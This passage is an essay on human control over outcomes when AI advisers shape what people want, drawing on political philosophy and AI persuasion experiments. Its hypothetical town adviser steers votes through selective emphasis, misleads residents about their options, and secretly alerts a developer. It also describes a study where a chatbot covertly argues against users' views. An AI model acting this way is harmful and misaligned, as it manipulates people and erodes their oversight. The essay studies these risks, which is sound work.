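# Human control over outcomes when AI systems shape what people want

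## What does it mean for people to control an outcome?

People control an outcome when what happens depends, in the right way, on what they want. Political theorists have long studied this idea in their work on power and liberty. It now also matters in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Companies are building AI systems that may come to match or exceed people at most kinds of work, and a minimal standard for a good transition to such systems is that humanity survives and stays in control.

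Control is harder to recognise than survival, and the people who worry most about losing it have seldom defined it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, reviewed the literature on "loss of control" and found no common meaning, although a Californian statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both give developers duties concerning it. Some definitions describe AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, while others describe a failure of human oversight. Several imply that people have no clear way to regain control once they have lost it, but the European code leaves recovery possible.

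Most of these definitions concern control of the AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that this differs from control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. People might tightly constrain every AI system and still fail to get what they want, or they might get it reliably with little direct control of the software. Control over outcomes is what matters for the minimal standard, because hardly anyone values overseeing software for its own sake.

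### Getting what one wants, and luck

Suppose a town owns a valley and has to choose between damming it for a reservoir and restoring it as a wetland. The residents ask an AI adviser questions for some weeks and then vote. The council always carries out the vote, and a court would force it to if it hesitated. The town votes for the reservoir and gets it.

A *want*, or preference, is used here to mean the possible outcome that a person or group favours, so the town's want is the option most voters favour. This is a simplification, because collective decisions raise their own difficulties. The town got what it wanted, but did it control what happened to the valley?

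Whether an outcome matches what people want doesn't settle whether they control it. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, the economist Amartya Sen imagines a woman called Natasha who decides, after thinking it over, to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians of society force her to stay indoors, they plainly violate her freedom. Sen thinks they violate it just as plainly if they order her to go out, even though she would have chosen to go out anyway.

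The political philosopher Brian Barry made the distinction between getting an outcome and controlling it more precise in his essay "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?". *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his definitions. *Luck* is the probability that you get what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* is the amount by which trying raises that probability. Suppose Ann gets her way on planning matters 80 per cent of the time if she stays at home and 90 per cent if she campaigns. Her luck is 0.8 and her decisiveness is 0.1. Ben gets his way 10 per cent of the time if he stays at home and 90 per cent if he campaigns, so his luck is 0.1 and his decisiveness is 0.8. The results of their campaigns alone would not reveal this difference, because both get their way 90 per cent of the time when they campaign.

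For Barry, a person's power depends on how strongly other people's preferences can oppose hers while she still decides the outcome. Happening to share interests with a powerful friend makes her luckier but no more powerful. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's approach, asks how probable it is that you get what you want by acting, across all the possible worlds that differ from ours only in what everybody else prefers. In conversation with Boag, Dowding says that some people who look powerful because they get so many things have very few resources, and he calls them lucky.

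Dowding describes the owners of capital as "systematically lucky", since governments in capitalist democracies tend to favour them without their having to intervene. Lukes and Haglund think this excuses too many people. A government's electoral prospects depend heavily on how businesses behave, they argue, so owners constrain politicians simply by running their businesses. They add that chance alone can't plausibly explain outcomes that match a group's interests year after year.

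They seem right about that, and the problem is the word "trying". Ann may get what she wants without trying because events happen to go her way, or because officials already take care to do what she wants. Barry's definition counts both cases as luck, though they are very different. We can tell them apart only by imagining a change in what Ann wants. Barry and Dowding's thought experiments mostly keep the person's own wants fixed and change everyone else's, which is sensible for asking who would win a fight but less useful for asking whether someone's wants affect the outcome.

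### The counterfactual account

Theorists of power have long relied on *counterfactuals*, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, treats Robert Dahl's 1957 definition as still the standard one: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Parietti objects that this definition is circular, because "can" means "has the power to". The same objection would apply to Gilabert's definition in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, which says that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs.

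Alvin Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) offers a way to define power without the word "can". Goldman thought existing analyses of power were too imprecise for questions such as how far a power elite dominates a country. His core proposal is that a person has power over an issue when the outcome would occur if she wanted it to, and would not occur if she wanted it not to.

Jack Nagel proposed something similar in a 1975 book, which defined power as a causal relation, actual or potential, between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. His earlier paper, *Some questions about the concept of power* (Nagel, 1968), had already taken up Dahl's suggestion about whether power requires some positive action by the person who holds it. The 1975 definition refers to preferences rather than actions, so it covers the armchair case. If officials do what Ann wants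 because she wants it, her preferences cause the result whether or not she does anything.

Sen reached a similar place by way of liberty. He had appraised the idea that liberty is a form of control in *Liberty as Control* (1982), and a year later he gave the example of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because they know that the patient would refuse it, even though they think the treatment would improve the chances of recovery. The patient chooses nothing. Sen nevertheless holds that the doctors serve the patient's liberty, because what happens follows what the patient would have chosen. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, calls this indirect control, as against the direct control of someone who does the choosing. (Sen himself kept the word "control" for the direct kind, so when he denied that liberty is all about control he was not rejecting the idea under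 discussion here.)

Pettit adds two conditions. First, a person's preference must be decisive whatever its content, so she must get A if she prefers A and B if she prefers B. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Sen (1987) observed in *Freedom of Choice* that standard consumer theory misses this, because it counts a shopper as no worse off when every item except her favourite disappears from the shelves. Second, the effect of her preference must not depend on somebody's goodwill. If a subject gets whatever she asks for because her master is kind, her preferences are decisive only until the master's mood changes. This is why the town has a court to uphold its vote.

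People don't have to supervise everything to have this kind of control. Pettit allows for what he calls *virtual* control, which he develops further in *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*. Others may act without consulting me, as long as I accept the arrangement only because it delivers what I prefer and would step in to change it if it stopped doing so. Most of the control anyone has over a water company is probably virtual, and most of the control people could hope to have over a heavily automated economy probably would be too.

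According to the counterfactual account of control, people control an outcome if, had they wanted something different, the outcome would have differed to match.

A causal diagram makes the account easier to apply. In such a diagram an arrow from A to B means that a change to A, with everything else held fixed, would change B. The town's diagram starts like this:

wants → vote → outcome

To test whether the town controls the choice, we change its want in the diagram to "wetland", leave the other circumstances alone, and follow the arrows. The majority votes for the wetland and the council restores it, so the town passes the test. In symbols, let *w* be the want, *c* the other circumstances, and *f*(*w*, *c*) the outcome. The town controls the choice if *f*(reservoir, *c*) = reservoir and *f*(wetland, *c*) = wetland. If both came out as "reservoir", the dam would be built whatever the town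 wanted, and a town that wanted it would merely be lucky. If the council always built the opposite of what people voted for, the town's wants would affect the outcome, but in the wrong direction. This is why the account needs the phrase "in the matching way".

The diagram also helps with a case that is easy to mistake for control. Suppose ten dry years make the residents want a reservoir and also lead the national government to build one without asking them. Arrows now run from drought to both the wants and the outcome, but no arrow runs from the wants to the outcome. Someone who surveyed fifty such towns would find that the outcome matched what residents wanted in every town, even though none of the towns had any control over it.

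### Setting goals as well as getting them

Chin and colleagues approach the subject from cybernetics and management, and define control more broadly. They consider a person or group to be in control if it can choose goals that are plausibly within reach and "not a foregone conclusion", and can then reach them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. Their shorthand for control is the ability to set and get goals.

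The qualifications exclude particular cases. Humanity can have the goal that the sun should rise tomorrow and can count on success, but it does not control the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Travelling faster than light is excluded because it is impossible. Winning the lottery is possible, but nobody can do it reliably without cheating. A lottery winner still passes the simplest form of the counterfactual test, because she wanted to win, bought a ticket and won, and if she had wanted not to win, she would not have bought it. But her wanting to win would not have led to a win if different balls had been drawn. Pettit similarly requires preference and result to be "robustly connected". In the notation above, the equations have to hold for a range of circumstances *c*, not only the actual ones. Chin and colleagues do not say how wide that range must be, and they leave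 "plausible" and "reliable" to be interpreted according to the context and by whoever sets the goal.

The larger change is that control now includes choosing the goal. Chin and colleagues observe that existing definitions describe how a process achieves an outcome but explain little about why anyone wants it. They distinguish being in control of a particular goal, which requires only a reliable means of reaching it, from being in control generally, which also requires the freedom to set, drop and replace goals. A traveller who hears that the road to the airport is blocked and books a later flight keeps control of her holiday by giving up the smaller goal of catching her original flight. Goals form a hierarchy in which day-to-day goals serve larger ones, with ideals at the top. Chin and colleagues grant that the beliefs and values behind people's goals "may not have always been consciously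 chosen".

AI systems can help with all this by suggesting options that nobody had thought of. They can also disrupt it, and Chin and colleagues rank the disruptions by severity. In the most severe cases, an AI system removes people's ability to set goals altogether, as when an autonomous weapon kills someone or a fault in a communications network stops a government from meeting. In less severe cases, it can damage that ability. People who overrate what their AI tools can do set goals they can't reach. Chin and colleagues also cite reports of "AI psychosis", in which people lose touch with reality after long exchanges with chatbots. Some of these people had no history of mental illness and were in psychiatric care after only twelve weeks of use. Less dramatically, officials may get so used to deferring to a machine that it effectively sets their strategy, and it can take years to discover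 that a strategy is bad. These examples don't establish how often such disruptions happen.

AI systems can also interfere with how people change their goals. An organisation that has paid heavily for a system built around one purpose may be unable or unwilling to change that purpose. A recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, could feed someone extreme material until he quits his job to join a violent group. Chin and colleagues count this as a loss of control because the man's lower goals now conflict with his higher ones. He still wants a fair and peaceful society, but what he now does works against it. Their reason is not that his new goal is bad, since control in their sense does not depend on whether goals are good.

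This test is usable but limited. It detects when an AI system sets a person's aims against each other. But if the recommender had changed the man's ideals along with his plans, his goals would again be consistent, and the test would find no conflict.

The town meets the definition comfortably. It can afford either project, neither will build itself, and the council reliably delivers whichever one wins the vote. Nor, let us suppose, does a reservoir conflict with anything the residents care about more. The adviser has played no part in these judgements, because it sits further back in the diagram:

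adviser → wants → vote → outcome

When we suppose that people wanted something else and work out what would follow, we disregard whatever caused their wants, including any influence from the adviser. The residents would have got a wetland if they had wanted one. This is true whether they made up their minds years ago and asked the adviser only about costs, or most of them leaned towards the wetland until the adviser's answers changed their minds.

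## How can outcomes follow what people want while people lack control?

The counterfactual account improves on Thomas Hobbes's simpler view that people are free as long as nothing stops them from doing what they actually want. Hobbes argued about free will with John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, in the 1640s, and Pettit turns part of their exchange into a short dialogue in his lecture notes. Bramhall asks whether a man who is deciding whether to play tennis is unfree if somebody closes the door of the court without his knowledge. Hobbes replies that the door is no impediment to him until he wants to play, so it hasn't hindered him if he decides to stay at home.

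This makes freedom too easy to get. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin observed that someone who can do little of what he wishes would "need only contract or extinguish" his wishes to become free. Berlin was discussing John Stuart Mill's definition of liberty, but the objection also applies to Hobbes. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, calls the objection devastating and applies it to a prisoner who learns to like prison. If only obstacles to what he prefers can make him unfree, he can free himself while still locked up.

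Berlin's alternative was that a person chooses freely only if every option is open to her, including those she doesn't intend to take. In the notation used for the town, the contented prisoner has *f*(stay, *c*) = stay, but he also has *f*(leave, *c*) = stay. He gets what he wants but fails the counterfactual test, as he should, because he would stay even if he wanted to leave.

Pettit thinks that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper could shut any of them whenever he liked, even if he happens not to. A person could then keep her doors open by staying on his good side. Pettit argues, in parallel with Berlin, that if the prisoner can't make himself free by adjusting his wants to suit the doors, she can't make herself free by ingratiating herself with the doorkeeper, because both adjustments leave the power over them unchanged.

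She lacks *non-domination*. A person has non-domination in a choice when nobody else can hinder any of her options at will. Someone who has that power but doesn't use it still has what Pettit calls standby control. For Pettit, a person can hinder an option by blocking it, by attaching a penalty to it, or by misleading the chooser about what it is or whether it is available.

### When someone else does the adapting

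The prisoner changes his own wants and the doorkeeper's subject changes her own behaviour, but Berlin also considered cases where someone else changes people's wants. A tyrant or "hidden persuader" (the phrase recalls the title of Vance Packard's book about advertising) conditions his subjects or customers until they lose their original wishes and embrace the form of life he has invented for them. Berlin thought this created "the very antithesis of political freedom", even though it would count as liberation if liberty were the ability to do what one wishes.

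The example doesn't say whether the tyrant has also locked the doors. If he has, the counterfactual account gives the right answer, because any subject who wanted to leave would find that she couldn't. But a tyrant who is good enough at conditioning people doesn't need locks. He can leave every door open, and any subject who wanted to leave could do so, but none of them wants to. The objection to Hobbes depended on a closed door, so it doesn't apply to this case.

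So it matters a good deal who changes a person's wants. When the prisoner learns to like prison, he is responding to a constraint, and we can complain about the constraint. When the tyrant changes people's wants, he can control them without a constraint. This also gives him more control than walls could, because he can get people to volunteer for things as well as keep them from leaving.

Does non-domination fare better as a test? It does in part. If the tyrant could lock the doors again tomorrow, he dominates his subjects however they feel about him. And since misleading people about their options counts as hindering them, an AI adviser that could deceive a town at will would dominate it even while telling the truth. (This assumes that the adviser, or the company behind it, is the kind of agent that can have a will. Pettit's theory needs one.)

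Suppose, though, that the adviser has no power over the options and says only true things, but chooses which ones to mention, how often and in what tone. The wetland stays on the ballot at the same price. Pettit's definition of hindering includes manipulating how people perceive or understand an option, so he could perhaps stretch it to cover this case, but that depends on what counts as manipulation. His theory is about what others can do to a person's options, and here only her ranking of them changes.

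Berlin described a broader objection when he set out the ideas of Immanuel Kant, for whom people create their own values. On that view, all "thought control and conditioning" treats people as material for somebody else's purposes, even when the purposes are kind. But the view belongs to a tradition that equates freedom with self-mastery, and Berlin distrusted where that tradition led. Reformers who believe they know what a person's rational self would want can force it on her and call the result her own freedom. The counterfactual account avoids this, which is part of its appeal, because it takes people's wants as they are and lets nobody overrule them. But it does the same with wants that somebody else has produced.

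### The town and its adviser

The town choosing between a reservoir and a wetland shows how large the resulting gap can be. Suppose the AI adviser has an aim, meaning only that its training or its owner's instructions make its answers tend to favour one option. Suppose too that the residents lean one way or the other before they first consult it. The probabilities below are invented for illustration and show how likely the town is to vote for the reservoir.

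| | Residents first leaned towards the reservoir | Residents first leaned against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser aims at the reservoir | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Adviser aims at the wetland | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The council carries out every vote, so switching the vote from wetland to reservoir raises the probability of a reservoir from 0 to 1. Switching the adviser's aim from wetland to reservoir raises it by 0.90 when the first leaning is held fixed, from 0.07 to 0.97 if that leaning is toward the reservoir and from 0.03 to 0.93 if it is toward the wetland. Switching the first leaning from wetland to reservoir, with the adviser's aim held fixed, raises it by only 0.04. These differences resemble Barry's measure of decisiveness.

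The example extends to many towns with the same arrangement. Residents first leaned one way in half the towns and the other way in the rest. The advisers' aims are also evenly split, and are unrelated to those leanings. Every town gets what it votes for. The outcome matches the adviser's aim in 95 per cent of towns, but matches the residents' first leaning in only 52 per cent, barely better than chance.

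Each town still passes the counterfactual test, because the test sets the town's want directly, which removes the adviser's influence on it. Without this step, we couldn't tell real control from a coincidence like the one the drought produced. But it also hides the fact that, in practice, the adviser's aim almost entirely determines what the town wants.

One could object that we tested the wrong want. The residents' first leaning was also a want, and if we set that by hand and follow the arrows, the town fails badly, scoring 0.04 out of a possible 1. The phrase "had they wanted something different" doesn't specify when their wants would have differed, and the verdict can depend on which time we choose.

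Testing the earlier want is an improvement, but as a general rule it would also count it as a loss of control when people change their minds for good reasons. Suppose a hydrologist tells the residents that the rock under the valley won't hold water. Their first leaning may then make as little difference to the vote as it does in the table, but nobody would say that she had taken control of the valley away from them. She would have argued the other way if the rock had been sound, whereas the adviser's aim in the example depends on nothing that the residents care about.

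Suppose every adviser aimed at whatever its town first leaned towards. Towns that leaned towards the reservoir would vote for it with probability 0.97, and towns that leaned against it with probability 0.03. The first leaning would then change the probability by 0.94, although the advisers would be exactly as persuasive as before. So to know how much people's original wants count, we need to know what sets a system's aim as well as how much power it has to change wants. The towns still have a doorkeeper, however, since nothing guarantees that the advisers will go on taking their aims from the residents.

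Now suppose the council also gives the building work to the same AI system, which carries out each vote exactly. The system then satisfies wants that it helped shape, and the match between wants and outcomes makes the residents seem to be in charge. This is *self-ratifying control*. An auditor who compared the votes with the results would find no discrepancy. Residents would tell pollsters that they had got what they asked for, and the court that could enforce the votes would never hear a case. These checks are worth having because they would expose a council that ignored its voters, but they would not reveal the system's influence on what voters want. If the system became more persuasive, the checks would still find nothing wrong, and the majorities might even grow.

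The probabilities would be the same whether or not anyone intended the tilt in the adviser's answers. The company that built the adviser may have no opinion about valleys, and the tilt could be a by-product of training that nobody has noticed.

### Wants that sink, and wants that never form

The adviser in the table steers people from one available option to the other. People's wants can also shrink to fit what is available. The social theorist Jon Elster called this "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. This differs from a Stoic deliberately training himself to want less.

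Elster criticized the idea that a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them can hardly justify keeping them from him.

Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, defines adaptive preferences exactly. A person starts with a set of options *A*, which then shrinks to *B* when her best option is removed. Her preferences are adaptive if this loss causes her to rank the best option in *B* strictly above the one she lost. In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government closes every medical school, after which he would rather be a farmer.

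The change in Bob's preferences causes a problem for measures of freedom based on preferences. Puppe and Xu compare two sets of options by pooling them, finding the person's favourite in the pool, and checking which of the sets contains it. Before Bob adapts, his favourite is medicine. Only the original set contains it, so the closures have made him less free. After he adapts, his favourite is farming, which both sets contain, so the closures have apparently not reduced his freedom. Costella answers that such rankings should use preferences to determine what an option adds to a person's ability to express himself by choosing. Bob expresses something about himself by taking up farming only if he could have turned medicine down.

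That seems a fair description of what Bob loses when the schools close. It is less useful if the schools stay open and an AI careers adviser talks him out of applying, because he then has both options and turns one down.

The counterfactual account correctly implies that Bob, as Costella describes him, lacks control over his career, because he would have found the schools shut had he still wanted to be a doctor. Measuring control by satisfaction would miss this, since in cases of sour grapes people stop wanting what they can't have. But the counterfactual account runs into trouble when an option is available and people falsely believe it isn't. Pettit's notes mention that one person might lock another's door, jam it or conceal that it exists. Suppose the town's adviser says, wrongly, that the national regulator never approves wetlands, and the residents learn to love the dam. Had they wanted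 the wetland and voted for it, the regulator would have approved it within a month, so they pass the counterfactual test.

When people want less of a service, the supply can also shrink, which makes them want it even less. For example, an AI system that plans a region's services might offer only what people ask for. Few people ask for evening buses, so it cancels them, and after a year or two those who used to ask have bought cars. If enough residents wanted the buses again, the system would restore them, so the residents have control by the counterfactual test. The system never overruled anybody, but the supply influenced what people wanted at least as much as the reverse.

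Steering and sinking both leave a trace, because people wanted one thing and later wanted another. The hardest case to detect is one in which people never form a contrary want. Steven Lukes made this case famous in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), which distinguishes three dimensions of power. The first is winning open disputes. The second is keeping awkward issues off the agenda, so that no dispute takes place. In both, somebody has a grievance. The third is shaping what people perceive and prefer, so that no grievance arises.

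Lukes drew his main example from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities. East Chicago, Indiana, adopted pollution controls in 1949, but its neighbour Gary, which was about as dirty, did not adopt them until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary as a company town, and Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power kept the subject from coming up for years, even though it did very little in public. Lukes thought it safe to assume that, other things being equal, people would rather not be poisoned, even if they never say so.

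He could assume this because nearly everyone dislikes being poisoned. It is much harder to say what people would have wanted done with a valley. Suppose a town leans towards building the reservoir, and its adviser is aiming for the same outcome. The adviser answers questions about the height of the dam and the price of concrete, and the wetland hardly comes up. A researcher who surveyed the residents before and after would find no change, and might reasonably conclude that the adviser had no effect. That may be right. But suppose the adviser's answers would have led residents back to the dam if a few of them had started asking about herons. The adviser would then have had standby control over what residents wanted, much as Pettit's doorkeeper has standby control over people's options, even if it never had to intervene.

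On the counterfactual account, the residents of this town control what happens to the valley because the council would honour a vote for the wetland, even if there is no realistic way for such a vote to come about. To show that something has gone wrong, a critic has to say what the residents would have wanted under better conditions, and what those conditions are. Lukes's opponents have pressed him on this point for fifty years.

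### When wanting something changes whether you can have it

The phrase "had they wanted something different" also has a technical flaw. Groucho Marx joked that he didn't want to belong to any club that would have him as a member. Suppose a club would gladly have him, and he therefore doesn't want to join. Whether he belongs is plainly up to him, since he need only fill in the form. But if he had wanted to join, that would have been because the club was turning people like him away, so he wouldn't have got in. He therefore seems to fail the test even though membership is up to him.

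Pettit deals with this in a footnote. He suggests asking what would have happened if the person had *tried* to take the option, rather than if he had wanted it. If Groucho had tried to join the club, he would have succeeded, so the option was open to him.

The repair works for Groucho, although the causal diagram could have handled his case without it. The arrow runs from the club's policy to what he wants. If we make him want to join and leave the policy unchanged, the club admits him.

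The diagram doesn't help when the arrow runs the other way, from the want to what is available. Some clubs, for example, turn away anyone who seems eager. Similarly, a buyer might be indifferent to a house she could afford at the asking price, while the seller would double the price if he noticed that she wanted it. If everything else stayed the same, wanting the house would put it out of her reach. By Pettit's repaired test, the house is available to her, because she would have got it had she tried to buy it while still indifferent. But it is available only as long as she doesn't want it, which is a strange sort of control to have over where she lives. The original wording gives a better result here.

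An AI system that talks to people every day could notice much more of what they want than sellers do, and notice it earlier. Suppose the town's AI adviser would detect the first signs of enthusiasm for a wetland and tip off a developer, who would buy the land before the vote. Nobody becomes enthusiastic, so the land stays on the market. If the residents had tried to get the wetland, with everything before the attempt unchanged, they would have succeeded. But if they had first come to want it, the developer would have bought the land within the week. Checking only whether the residents would succeed if they tried therefore misses this arrangement.

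Pettit's wording has a second cost, which is clear from where trying comes in the chain:

adviser → wants → trying → outcome

Testing for control by changing what people try to do, rather than what they want, starts one step further from the adviser. The town passes this test without anyone having to consider what it wants. The test also brings back the older difficulties with "trying". Ann gets her way without having to try, because officials anticipate her wishes, and Sen's unconscious patient can't try anything. Yet what each of them wants affects what happens.

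It seems best, then, to keep "wanted" and state the procedure explicitly. We leave everything that came before the want as it was, change the want, and include all the effects of that change, including anything an AI system would do on noticing it. This handles the cases of Groucho, the house and the developer, but not the case in which the adviser determined what the residents want before we run the test. Whether a more elaborate formula could handle that case is a separate problem.

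### Who holds the last link?

Defenders of the counterfactual account can reply that the residents still hold the last causal link, because the adviser cannot build the dam unless they vote for it. On this view, the adviser has influence over the residents, which is different from control. A town still controls what happens to its valley when a good speech changes how people vote. If shaping what people want were enough to take away their control, nobody would ever have had any, because teachers, neighbours, relatives and newspapers do it all the time.

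People keep some control when outcomes follow what they want, even if someone else shapes those wants. Compare a town whose adviser is very persuasive with a town whose council ignores the vote. In the first town, a retired engineer who reads the old flood records and goes from door to door could change enough minds to stop a dam, while in the second, changing minds would achieve nothing. As long as outcomes depend on what people want, people can correct a mistake, including one that someone has talked them into. It would be foolish to give up that ability because they might use it badly.

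But influence and control differ only in degree, and we can use the account itself to distinguish them. We can apply Goldman's definition of power to the adviser by replacing what a person wants with what the adviser aims at. Whether the adviser aims at the reservoir or the wetland, the town gets it about 95 per cent of the time. Most politicians have less power than that over their own policies. Anyone who says that the residents have control because the outcome follows their wants must therefore accept that the adviser has control too, and not just influence.

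The defender could accept this and say that the town and the adviser both have control. That is coherent, since one person can control an outcome through another. A ship always goes where the helmsman steers, and he nearly always steers as the captain orders. He controls the rudder and could refuse an order, but nobody would say he decides where the ship goes. The residents are in a similar position because their choices are the last step before the outcome, but unlike the helmsman, they don't know that someone else is directing them.

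So whether the reply succeeds depends on how the rest of the chain is built. It succeeds when the adviser's effect is modest. If the figures in the example were reversed, with 0.04 for the adviser's aim and 0.90 for the first leaning, "influence" would be the right word. Researchers can measure how strongly real systems move people. The reply also succeeds when other sources can change what people want. Residents who hear from rival advisers with different aims, from a local paper and from people who have lived beside a reservoir can come to want the wetland whatever any one adviser does. The engineer's campaign is a real possibility only if her neighbours judge her leaflet without first asking the adviser that persuaded them to want the dam.

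The last link is most valuable when people can use it more than once. If a town votes every year on how to manage a meadow, residents can reverse last year's decision once the persuasion behind it has worn off. But when the town has only one vote on whether to flood a valley, residents who were persuaded have to change their minds before the flooding begins.

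## How much do AI persuasion and content ranking change what people want?

In the invented example of the town, switching the adviser's aim changed the probability of a reservoir by 0.90. Large randomised experiments with real AI systems have produced widely varying results. In one 2026 experiment, chatbots moved support for the same policy by either 21 percentage points or 1, depending on how the subject came up.

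### Changing beliefs and changing wants

When the hydrologist told the residents that the rock under the valley wouldn't hold water, she changed a belief about how things are, which can be true or false. She also changed what they wanted, because they wanted a reservoir mainly for cheap water and a leaking one wouldn't supply it. They still wanted cheap water as much as before. Someone else might have changed the vote without altering any belief about rock or money, by getting the residents to care less about their bills and more about herons.

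Some experiments measure only beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics. They found that it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Someone who gives up a mistaken belief about the economy may still favour the same policies, so results like this are only indirect evidence about human control over outcomes.

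Most political experiments measure attitudes, usually by asking how strongly people agree that the government should do something. Someone who favours a policy prefers one possible outcome to others, so such an attitude is a want in the sense used here, though perhaps a shallow one. Other researchers measure choices, such as whether someone signs a petition. Choices are often better evidence than survey answers, but they can change while wants stay the same, as when someone who always agreed with a petition finally signs it. To show that a want has changed permanently, researchers have to follow up with the same people months later, and they seldom do.

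### Arguing in the open

The largest set of experiments measured attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 UK adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most then talked, for nine minutes on average, with one of 19 AI language models instructed to argue for a particular stance. Afterwards they rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

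The average version of the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its side. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

The models were most persuasive when told to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Giving them personal information about the listener added less than one point, despite a common fear that AI will study each person and find the argument that works on them. Telling them to use moral appeals tailored to the listener's values worked worse than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in the larger experiments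 a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

So these systems seem to change what people want mostly by changing what they believe, as the hydrologist did. But she chose her side by looking at the rock, whereas researchers assigned the models theirs, and the same models would have argued the opposite if asked. Their facts were also less reliable than hers. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and rated 81 per cent of them as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The models' persuasiveness probably didn't come from false claims, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making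 many claims quickly.

A related experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, measured support for candidates. Brief chats with AI moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, including Harris and Trump supporters before the 2024 American election (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The American conversations took about six minutes and moved support by nearly four points out of a hundred (PsyPost, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*). That is much less than in the policy results, as one might expect in a presidential race where most people have already made up their minds, but considerably more than campaigns usually get from a video advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise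 found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

The *Nature* participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding the attempt. Inaccuracy was a problem here too. Commentators Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai wrote that such persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the models are explicitly told to be truthful.

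*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with highly skilled human persuaders, a harder test than comparing it with advertisements. The comparison matters because a defender of human control could say that people have always had to cope with skilled persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they talked to weren't told whether they were typing to a human or a machine.

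The debaters moved attitudes by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Of the people who initially opposed the stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, which helped a little at most. The gap closed when the AI had to write messages as short as the debaters' and take as long over them. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation rather than 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

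Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up. A listener who has heard 37 relevant claims is therefore not necessarily better placed to decide than one who has heard 12.

### When people act without changing their minds

The same team also measured how much people chose to donate. They gave people a £1 bonus and had them talk to either an AI or a canvasser from the firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then asked how much of the bonus people wanted to give to the charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

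Larger sacrifices might be harder to obtain, but AI can persuade people to do more than give away pennies. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults whether they would sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 in the second.

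Across the different models and strategies, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on people's attitudes and the effect on signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, although all eight worked. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

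Much of this effect was therefore mobilisation. An adviser that gets people to act on wants they already have is affecting the causal diagram's arrow from wants to votes, not the earlier arrow from the adviser to those wants. If the town's adviser encouraged only the reservoir's supporters to turn out, it could win the vote for the dam without changing what any resident wanted.

### Why covert persuasion has done so little

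In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject that ordinary users might never raise. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks they divided the users at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everybody) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other users had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

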